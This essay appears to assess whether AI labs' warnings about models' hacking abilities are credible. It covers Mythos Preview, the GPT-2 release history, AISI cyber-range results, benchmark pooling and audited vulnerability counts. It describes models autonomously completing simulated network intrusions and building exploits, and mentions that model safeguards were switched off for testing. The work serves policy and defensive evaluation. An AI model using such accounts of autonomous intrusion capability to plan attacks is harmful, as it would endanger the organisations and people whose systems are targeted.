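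Waiting for verification is also risky. A hospital's head of security can't suspend judgement for six months, but has to decide this week whether to speed up patching, which is worth doing even if the warning turns out to be exaggerated. Within about a week of the Mythos announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute had published an independent evaluation, which the New Statesman columnist quotes. The institute called the model "a step up" on earlier ones but could not say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended systems.

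Anthropic's main reply to the demand for evidence is that nobody can safely publish a flaw that has no patch. This is a good reason to withhold technical details, because almost all the flaws were still unpatched in April and a full list would have helped criminals. But it does not justify withholding summary figures, such as how many reports reviewers rejected, how many repeated known problems, or how an older model did on the same code with the same budget. These figures would not help an attacker find the flaws. The reply also gets weaker with time, since this reason for keeping a flaw secret no longer applies once it is patched.

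A company could also let outsiders check its claims without publishing everything. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models, recommends letting a neutral third party decide who gets early access to an unreleased model. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they reported something unflattering. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners itself, so their reports, even when honest, lack this protection.

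### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

In February 2019 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, made a similar complaint about OpenAI. It took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold most of GPT-2, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Critics of Mythos Preview often bring up GPT-2. The New Statesman columnist says OpenAI told the world that GPT-2 would be dangerous in the wrong hands and then released it anyway, and predicts that Anthropic will do the same with Mythos.

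OpenAI's actual claims were milder. It announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, could continue a passage for a page or more. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full one "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It listed four such applications: misleading news articles, impersonating people online, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. These harms are real, but far less serious than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's present definition of severe harm. The post does not contain the words "too dangerous to release", which a critic used in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* to describe the media coverage.

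The post was also full of hedges. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to give people more time to discuss what such models might do. It said the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The model produced reasonable text in about half of its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and could do badly on technical ones.

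The evidence was thin, as EFF said. OpenAI showed benchmark scores and samples that its staff had picked by hand. It had not tested whether readers believed the fake articles, or whether the model made a disinformation campaign any cheaper. OpenAI was speculating in its passage on misuse, which begins "We can also imagine".

OpenAI then released larger versions over nine months, a process it called staged release. A larger version has more parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

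| 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Concern about deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Higher risk than the small version, but substantially lower than the full one |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

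Outside partners studied GPT-2 in the meantime. In *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI described Cornell University research in which 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles, to imitate how a propagandist would work. In a later survey, described in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the next largest version scored 6.72. OpenAI gave this small difference as one reason for releasing the full model. Another partner, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could train the model further to produce propaganda for four ideologies, but didn't find any who had.

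*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI also looked for people planning to misuse GPT-2. Researchers monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some talk of using the model for spam and phishing, but no sign of anyone writing the code. The people discussing misuse had little technical understanding, and the researchers thought that media attention to GPT-2 had prompted the talk. If so, the publicity around the warning had given some people the idea. The paper concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was "not as immediate as we previously thought".

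This doesn't settle whether the original worry was mistaken. The researchers could not see what governments and sophisticated criminals were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. For most of the period, people outside OpenAI and its partners had only the smaller versions, so the withholding may partly explain the lack of misuse. But a student group published a similar model before OpenAI released its own, and some researchers told MIT Technology Review that such replications had made the withholding pointless. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release "a useful experiment". The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* had defended the original decision, arguing that developers should consider misuse before publishing.

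People did misuse the next model, GPT-3, but not quite in the way OpenAI had expected. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company reported that it had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3. It had focused on political influence campaigns, but then encountered advertisements for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies.

A warning can also be wrong about timing. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Jack Clark, one of the people behind the 2019 post, comparing the decision to a trade in which an investor correctly foresees what will happen but misjudges when. By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20. Clark had by then co-founded Anthropic with Dario and Daniela Amodei and others. Both Amodeis are also credited on the 2019 post, so the critics who connect GPT-2 with Mythos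 are talking about some of the same people.

GPT-2 is still an imperfect precedent. In 2019 OpenAI imagined harms from text that was sometimes convincing. In 2026 Anthropic presented working exploits, as well as software flaws that maintainers confirmed by fixing them, so its evidence about capability was much stronger. Its forecast was also much more alarming, but it resembled OpenAI's in that people who had seen a new capability were predicting what strangers would do with it. Judging from GPT-2, the predicted timing and form of the harm deserve more doubt than the capability.

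Jones places claims about GPT-2's successors in a longer history of failed predictions by technology executives. In 2004 Bill Gates said that spam would be gone in two years, and about fifteen years ago Elon Musk said that someone would walk on Mars within ten years. These predictions were promises, but they suggest that technology executives overestimate how soon a technology will change the world, which is relevant to their warnings too. Measuring how often AI companies give false warnings would require listing all their dated warnings and counting how many came true. GPT-2 would be a doubtful entry because OpenAI gave no date and no measure of harm that could have proved its warning wrong.

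### Real skill, ordinary danger

Many sceptics accept that the models are good at attacking software. They doubt that this makes a catastrophe likely.

The best-known general argument comes from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their work, Narayanan separates inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slower process of adopting those products and changing how people work. He sees a big gap between models and products, and argues that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. As a writer in *Prospect* explains, he expects AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, neither of which required a complete overhaul of law and politics.

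A criminal gang would have to go through the same stages, building tools around the model, learning when to trust them and fitting them into the way it makes money. But regulators, liability and purchasing committees, which slow adoption in a hospital or a bank, hardly affect a gang. According to the New Statesman columnist, most criminals found the first chatbots made for them laughable, but in the past year or two they have started using the same commercial models as everyone else. If attackers adopt AI faster than the organisations they attack, slow adoption in society at large puts defenders at a disadvantage.

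A 2026 rebuttal, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the sceptics' view of AI as normal technology is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The same could be said of any reassuring view. This argument has the same weakness as the sceptics' objection that the companies' warnings are marketing, because a motive for believing something doesn't make it false.

#### A long series of small steps

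Newport argues that Mythos continued a trend that began years earlier. In 2024, GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of the known vulnerabilities that researchers gave it, while GPT-3.5 exploited almost none. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it reported using the model to find more than 500 zero-days, some of them decades old. Two months later, it reported finding "thousands" with Mythos. Newport calls the rise in CyberGym scores solid progress rather than a "nightmarish leap".

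He is right that the ability wasn't new. But steady progress on one measure can hide a jump on another. In Anthropic's Firefox tests, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview differed far more at building exploits than you would expect from their CyberGym scores. A gradual improvement can also have sudden effects if it takes a model from failing at a task almost every time to succeeding often enough to be worth the money.

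If cheaper models can do the same work, as sceptics argue, Anthropic overstated how special Mythos is, but attackers already have the ability that Anthropic was worried about.

#### Attackers have enough flaws already

Most organisations leave many known flaws unpatched, so discovering more might not change much. The New Statesman columnist reports that users take a year or more to patch many vulnerabilities and never patch many others, because the repair might mean shutting down a factory. Criminals have also automated their routine work. The typical time between breaking into a network and handing the access to a buyer has fallen from eight hours or more in 2022 to a little over 20 seconds. In this account, much of the hacking that people fear from Mythos has already happened without brilliant exploits.

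This is a strong reason to doubt that newly discovered flaws will cause a catastrophe, but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk from models that develop exploits. A criminal can't use an old, unpatched flaw without an exploit for it, so a model that builds exploits easily makes more of those flaws usable. How much this matters depends on whether attackers were already short of exploits, which has to be checked against data on real attacks. The columnist also suggests that Anthropic may be nervous because so many systems were already vulnerable.

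#### Defenders have the model too

Besides an exploit, an attacker needs access, time, resources, skill and sometimes luck, according to Zhang, an expert at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU, 2026). Zhang also points out that existing defences can make a flaw hard to use even after someone has found it. Newport quotes another specialist, Philo Groves, who noted that Anthropic's Firefox exploits worked only with common security features turned off. Zhang adds that defenders can search their own code and databases directly, while attackers usually have to work from outside.

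By contrast, Florian Tramèr, a professor of cyber security at ETH Zurich quoted by The Week, says a lone hacker can now try thousands of variants of an attack and move on when one fails. Extra barriers still slow the attacker, but much less than when a person had to work through each of them by hand. The advantage Zhang describes helps only defenders who use it. A software company can run a model on its own code every night, but a small hospital may not have the code for its scanners or anyone to do the work.

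Ari Herbert-Voss, who heads the security firm RunSybil and co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, compares the present with the arrival of fuzzing in the 2000s. According to a summary of his conference talk, daily.dev's *Parsing agentic offensive security’s existential threat*, he thinks that people are still essential for checking the models' findings and judging how much they matter, and that Mythos shows major gains only on shallow, low-severity bugs. But he also says that the time from bug to exploit fell from five months in 2023 to ten hours in 2026. A patch can take a week or more to reach most machines, so it is hard to see how security work could carry on as before.

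Anthropic's researchers make the same comparison with fuzzing, and they too expect defenders to benefit most in the end. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many organisations will be too slow over the next few years, and how badly attackers will hurt them. *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat* (Mohammad Ahmad, 2026) says the model "doesn't rewrite the rules of the game", but reports that its speed and scale worry researchers. The two sides give similar advice. *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* (Krishanu Borah, 2026) calls Mythos "an audit you have already failed", while also warning against treating it as a weapon that arrived overnight.

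Ordinary dangers can also become very large. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, as Anthropic roughly estimates, a 40 percent increase would add $200 billion. That would fall within OpenAI's definition of severe harm if damage spread across many attacks counts. The people affected would experience it as more frauds, ransom demands and cancelled appointments.

### Harms already here

The last objection is that even an accurate warning may distract journalists and politicians from the harm that AI does now. Jones lists copyright theft, bias and environmental damage, and says people may suspect that the companies talk about larger dangers to mask these. He also mentions the suspicion that companies want regulation because it would raise their rivals' costs.

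Vinsel makes a related complaint about researchers. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary of his 2024 essay, describes academics who publicly denounce the harms of technology but choose to study the latest hyped invention, which few people use and has not yet hurt anyone. He wants them to start with what is already causing pain.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 gives some support to the claim that talk of catastrophe crowds out other concerns. The company had designed its rules and monitoring around the misuse it expected, such as political disinformation, but other kinds turned out to be common. However, the company did adapt, and the episode concerns its own priorities, not those of the public or lawmakers. To establish the claim, a critic would need evidence that other concerns would otherwise have received more money, legislation or research. Neither Jones nor the summary of Vinsel's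 essay offers any.

The two concerns can also support each other. Quicker patching and better-funded security would help protect a hospital from criminals both now and in the future, though they would not address copyright or bias. Jones himself considers AI-built bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure serious risks, and he objects to the exaggeration partly because it makes people less likely to believe in these risks.

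### What would answer each argument

The arguments call for different evidence because they dispute different things.

| Argument | What it disputes | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The warning sells the product | Motive | Whether the company accepts costs that an advertiser would avoid |
| The evidence is withheld | Whether anyone has established the capability | Tests by outsiders and independent review of the reported flaws |
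| The companies have cried wolf | Their judgement about harm, especially its timing | A dated record of past warnings and what followed |
| The danger is ordinary | The amount and kind of harm | Data on real attacks, and comparisons of attackers with and without the model |
| Catastrophe distracts from present harms | Priorities | Evidence that attention to one took money or laws from the other |

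A successful outside test of Mythos would largely satisfy Newport, but Serazio and Narayanan could accept the result without changing their minds. A wave of attacks built with the model would be strong evidence against the ordinary-risk argument, but it would not show that Anthropic's motives were pure. If no such wave came, that would not show that the exploits did not work, since defenders might have used the warning to repair their systems in time.

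## Whether the models were a jump in offensive capability

Outsiders can test the first two steps of a warning, higher test scores and success on real targets, before anyone uses the model to commit a crime. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which doesn't sell AI models, has done much of this testing. It has measured models' hacking ability since 2023, often before their public release.

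### A simulated break-in

AISI uses two kinds of test, narrow tasks and cyber ranges. Each narrow task requires a particular skill, such as exploiting a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must complete every step of an attack. A model that gets stuck at one step may never reach the rest, so it can do well on narrow tasks and still make little progress on a range.

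The Last Ones, the range AISI used in April 2026, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from a first look around to complete control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, a little over a third more than the 16 completed by Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The result can look like steady progress or a breakthrough, depending on whether you compare average steps or complete takeovers.

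Mythos Preview also solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level narrow tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

The simulated company had no security staff and few of the defensive tools a real one might use. The model also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had been given network access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. But it got stuck in the office-computing part, so the failure doesn't reveal much about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

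These results may also understate the model's ability. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared that limit. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

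### How far ahead of the trend

Whether a model was a jump depends on how fast models were already improving, and they were improving quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March, a week before the Mythos announcement. According to the report, the best public models had gone in 18 months from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt, though none had finished it.

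AISI measures the pace of progress with time horizons. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each narrow task, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, so the horizon would grow almost sixfold in a year instead of less than threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

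AISI can't tell how much better the models are, because it has too few hard tasks. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI capped it at 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of its limit on the ranges. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

Another weakness is that AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The trend also depends on a small number of models, although the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of them is left out. In May, AISI did not know whether the two new models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

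#### Pooling fifteen benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to answer the question by combining the public evidence. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) introduced the Cyber-ECI, an index built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores, so it can place two models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. A simple average would not give a fair comparison, because few models have been tested on every benchmark and some benchmarks are much harder than others.

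Epoch fitted a straight line to the progress of the best models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90 percent confidence interval: three to 13 months), so at the earlier pace, a model this good would have arrived in about November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Because the intervals overlap, the index is better evidence that both models beat the trend than of the exact gap between them.

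Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from two new benchmarks for exploit development.

| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | 41, all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 898, in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs |
| Standard security defences | On | Off |
| Scoring | Credit for each of 16 capabilities gained, up to running any code the attacker wants | Credit only for running such code |

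Philo Groves complained that common security features were off in Anthropic's Firefox tests. The same complaint applies to ExploitGym but not to ExploitBench. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70 percent of its flaws can be exploited as fully as the test demands, so Epoch treats 65 percent as a perfect score.

The index isn't completely independent of the companies. Epoch took some scores from AISI and public leaderboards and others from the developers' reports. One test that raised Mythos Preview's position came from Anthropic. It consists of 405 smart contracts, programs that control money on a blockchain, and Mythos Preview exploited every one. But Mythos Preview also came out ahead on tests built by outsiders. On CyScenarioBench, which the security firm Irregular built to test complete attacks, it succeeded in 29.2 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark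 never succeeded. The companies reported these figures, and Irregular confirmed that they are comparable.

### Why GPT-5.5 looked just as good

Some sceptics argued in the spring that Anthropic must have exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and OpenAI had released it without causing a catastrophe. Epoch found two reasons for the apparent tie.

There were two versions of Mythos Preview. Some evaluators had used an early version from inside Anthropic, which was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing received a stronger one. This explains why AISI's first figure for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, three completions in ten attempts, was the same as its figure for GPT-5.5, while the stronger version managed six. Ten attempts per model are too few to establish a difference on their own, because two equally good models could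 easily end up three completions apart by luck. But only the stronger Mythos Preview had ever finished Cooling Tower, which is further evidence of a difference.

The other reason was that many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them. Epoch found that about 5 percent of CyberGym's problems were described too vaguely to solve, so the highest achievable score is at most about 95 percent, and Epoch suspects it is lower. Cal Newport had used CyberGym scores to argue that Mythos Preview was only a modest improvement. Anthropic later revised Opus 4.6's score to 74 percent, which narrows the gap between the two models further. But a small gap near the top of a saturated test is weak evidence that two models are equally capable.

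The sceptics' argument therefore fails for exploit development, where Epoch considers Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5. But the sceptics were partly right about Anthropic's rivals, since OpenAI had reached a similar level to the early Mythos Preview at almost the same time. AISI describes the improvements in both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest it has ever seen, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that recent gains are not limited to one model family.

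### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The evidence for a jump is much weaker for vulnerability discovery. Epoch knows of no unsaturated benchmark that measures how well a model finds flaws in source code. Glasswing partners reported finding many more flaws after they got access to Mythos Preview, but they also got a large allowance of free usage, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already searched.

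#### AISLE's first experiment

The best-known evidence for older and smaller models comes from AISLE, a firm whose own AI system finds and repairs vulnerabilities. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, took the faulty code behind flaws that Anthropic had showcased in April and gave it to small, cheap models, most of which anyone can download. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues from the results that success in this field depends more on the system around the model, which is what AISLE sells, than on the model itself.

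His main test used a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. AISLE gave eight models just the function that contained the flaw, told them it handled data arriving over a network, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost only 11 cents per million tokens.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight models reconstructed the whole chain of reasoning behind it. Another reconstructed part of it, and one classified the code as sound. In a third exercise, AISLE showed models a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't, and several small models gave the right answer where larger, more expensive ones failed. Fort concludes that no model is best at everything. However, he first ran the third exercise in May 2025, and Opus 4.6 now passes it.

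Recognising a flaw in a selected passage is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase, because someone has already done the searching. The prompt also hints that there is a flaw to find. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one reader compared the easier task to finding a needle among two pieces of straw instead of in a haystack.

A model can also pass such a test by flagging all code as vulnerable. After the post appeared, a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Repaired code closely resembles faulty code, so the models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code. But the FreeBSD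 kernel has about 35,000 files, so even one false alarm per hundred files would produce 350 false reports.

Fort acknowledged most of this. He called the results an upper bound on what the models could do in a fully autonomous search, and said he was disputing how exclusive Mythos's abilities were, not that it was very capable.

#### AISLE's reply

To answer the objection about searching, AISLE built a simple scanner that passes every file in a codebase to a cheap model. The model briefly describes the file, looks for flaws in it, and reviews each suspected flaw several times before deciding whether to keep it. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes running the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, 7.5 million lines of code, in ten hours. That scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the related experiments cost less than $100 in total.

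AISLE also tested the scanner on the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the repair. This time six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly did not flag the repaired code in 17 of 18. The extra rounds of review removed most of the false alarms, which supports Fort's claim that the system matters.

The full scan's automatic review left hundreds of suspected flaws, many of them false positives. Fort's team used more capable coding assistants to help check the top 30 to 40 and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and credited AISLE with the fix. Another appears to have been in the code for about 26 years, and its severity had not yet been decided. AISLE later reported that three FreeBSD security advisories were credited to it and three to Anthropic in the same release cycle, and that Anthropic had not found the flaws AISLE found.

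This answers much of the haystack objection, because it shows that a cheap model can find real flaws in a large codebase without anyone telling it where to look. It doesn't show that cheap models find them as well as Mythos Preview does. AISLE had tuned its prompts for the kinds of memory error that include the FreeBSD flaw, and its known-flaw test started from the file that contained the flaw. Fort also says the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. To settle the matter, someone would have to give both kinds of model the same unexamined code and budget, and have reviewers judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them.

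Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview may be comparable to an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at it. The improvement may be mostly that it reports fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Both save people time, because a model that can build an exploit can check for itself whether a suspected flaw is real.

#### Where AISLE agrees with Anthropic

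AISLE and Anthropic disagree much less about exploit development. AISLE asked the small models how an attacker could exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and they discussed it competently. But the attack Mythos Preview built was too large for the space the flaw allowed, so the model delivered it in pieces. None of the small models proposed this. Several suggested other solutions, which AISLE did not test. Fort concedes that exploit development may depend more on the most advanced models, but considers it less important for defenders, who mainly need to find and repair flaws.

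That is a reasonable view for someone choosing a defensive tool. But exploit development matters more for judging a warning about attackers, and it is the skill where outside evidence supports Anthropic's claim of a leap.

### Astra and the hardened network

OpenAI's model before GPT-6 Astra scored 78.5 percent on ExploitBench, according to the commentator Alex Goryachev. Astra got a perfect score, which OpenAI itself suspected was due to contamination. By September, therefore, the test that had helped reveal Mythos Preview's lead in the spring could no longer measure further progress. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39 percent on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. The newer flaws may have been harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised, but 39 percent is a safer guide than 100 to how it would do on unfamiliar code.

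Irregular tested Astra on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws, which is closer to real targets than any benchmark of old vulnerabilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate on easy tasks of 63 percent, up from 14 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On medium tasks, the rate rose from 15 to 30 percent. Sol did about equally well on both levels, which suggests that the difficulty ratings are rough. In a smaller experiment, also on a real system, AISI found that a frontier model could discover a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data, for less than £150. The route combined five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

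#### Zero Energy

AISI had said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy. It spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate groups of Windows systems, for the company's offices, management and research. The systems had endpoint protection, which watches individual machines for signs of attack, and AISI had not deliberately left any way in. The models began with no passwords and had to gain administrator control of the research systems.

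On 1 December AISI published results for Astra, a newer version called GPT-6.2 Astra, and Sol.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time per success | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, and the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In this case a public body with nothing to sell underestimated what models could do, whereas sceptics reasonably suspect companies of exaggerating it.

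The test was still easier in several ways than attacking a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No person or AI system was watching for intrusions and responding to them. One important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the most recent patches. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.

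The most awkward problem was that an error in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will correct the error and test models from both outside and inside the network.

AISI nevertheless describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", in a statement quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models experimented with unfamiliar systems and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in earlier ranges, and a larger budget or human guidance could improve their results. "A floor" is a fair description of the models' ability inside the simulation, but not of their chances against a real company, where they would have to get in from outside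 and avoid being noticed.

Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that the researchers thought the results also supported OpenAI's claim that both versions of Astra have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI had made that judgement three months earlier, so the test gives it real outside support. The support is weaker because a configuration error meant the models skipped part of the start. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can also qualify in two ways, by carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets or by producing zero-day exploits for many critical systems, and the test is relevant only to the first.

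Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports his comment that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. This comparison is his informed judgement about ordinary security practice, which AISI's test did not measure.

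### How soon others caught up

The month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI had a model roughly as capable as the early version. By December, AISI had seen two OpenAI models solve a much harder range than the one it had used to test Mythos Preview. But the published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI models, so they can't show whether Astra is better than Anthropic's newest models. AISI plans to test other companies' models on the range.

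Open-weight models matter more for how long defenders have to prepare. Anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer can't monitor it, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between the best open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, did about as well as February's Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks, but only as well as the previous November's Opus 4.5 on the ranges. A full attempt at a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model.

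Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it finished the 32-step range once in ten attempts, a little over three months after the Mythos announcement. On average it reached step 17, close to Opus 4.6's result, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 was therefore about three months behind the best closed models when measured by whether it could complete the attack at all, and about five months behind when measured by its typical performance.

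Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. AISI had warned in July that its measurements did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The main reason to doubt Haigh's forecast is that open models are still weak at exploit development. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, up from 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model, but it never managed to run its own code by exploiting any of the 41 flaws. The best closed models did so with about 20.

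## Whether the vulnerability counts hold up

Benchmarks and cyber ranges test a model on prepared targets, but Anthropic's best-known number is for ordinary software in daily use. In April the company announced that Mythos Preview had already found "thousands" of severe vulnerabilities in such software. It has since published enough for outsiders to check much of this claim.

### The April sample

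According to Carlini and colleagues, the model searched for flaws and rated the severity of each one as low, medium, high or critical. Security contractors hired by Anthropic then reviewed 198 of its reports. They gave the same rating as the model in 89 percent of cases and came within one level in 98 percent. If the other findings held up equally well, the researchers wrote, the model would have found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones. They acknowledged that they could not be certain of the ratings.

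Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that claims of thousands of severe flaws rested on just 198 reviews. Anthropic did extrapolate, but 198 would be a reasonable sample size if the findings had been chosen at random, since the true rate of agreement would then probably be within about five points of 89 percent. Anthropic instead sent its contractors the findings with the highest severity, so their verdict may not apply to the rest. Carlini and colleagues also don't say how many of the 198 reports described a flaw that turned out not to exist.

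Even a real bug may have nothing to do with security. Carlini and colleagues mention that Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found by Opus 4.6, and that all of them proved real on review. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, only 22 of those 112 reports concerned security, and 14, or one in eight, were high-severity vulnerabilities.

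### The May figures

On 22 May Anthropic published the results of a search for vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, with a figure for each stage of checking. Six outside security firms engaged by Anthropic did most of the review, and Anthropic's staff did a small part.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All candidate flaws, of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
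| Of those, reviewed by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 (90.6% of those reviewed) |
| Found to be real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 (62.4% of those reviewed) |

Reviewers rejected 165 of the 1,752 findings and decided that another 493 were real but less serious than the model had rated them. That is much worse than readers would have expected from the 89 percent agreement in April. Anthropic used the lower rate for its new projection. If 62.4 percent of all 6,202 findings are real and as serious as the model rated them, the total is about 3,870, which Anthropic gives as "nearly 3,900".

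The projection assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed findings were like the 1,752 reviewed ones. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose which to review first, but it says it prioritizes the more severe ones. That would probably make the projection too high, because a critical finding downgraded by one level still counts as severe, while a high-severity finding downgraded by one level doesn't. If critical findings were overrepresented in the reviewed sample, its findings would be more likely to still count as severe after review than the remaining ones.

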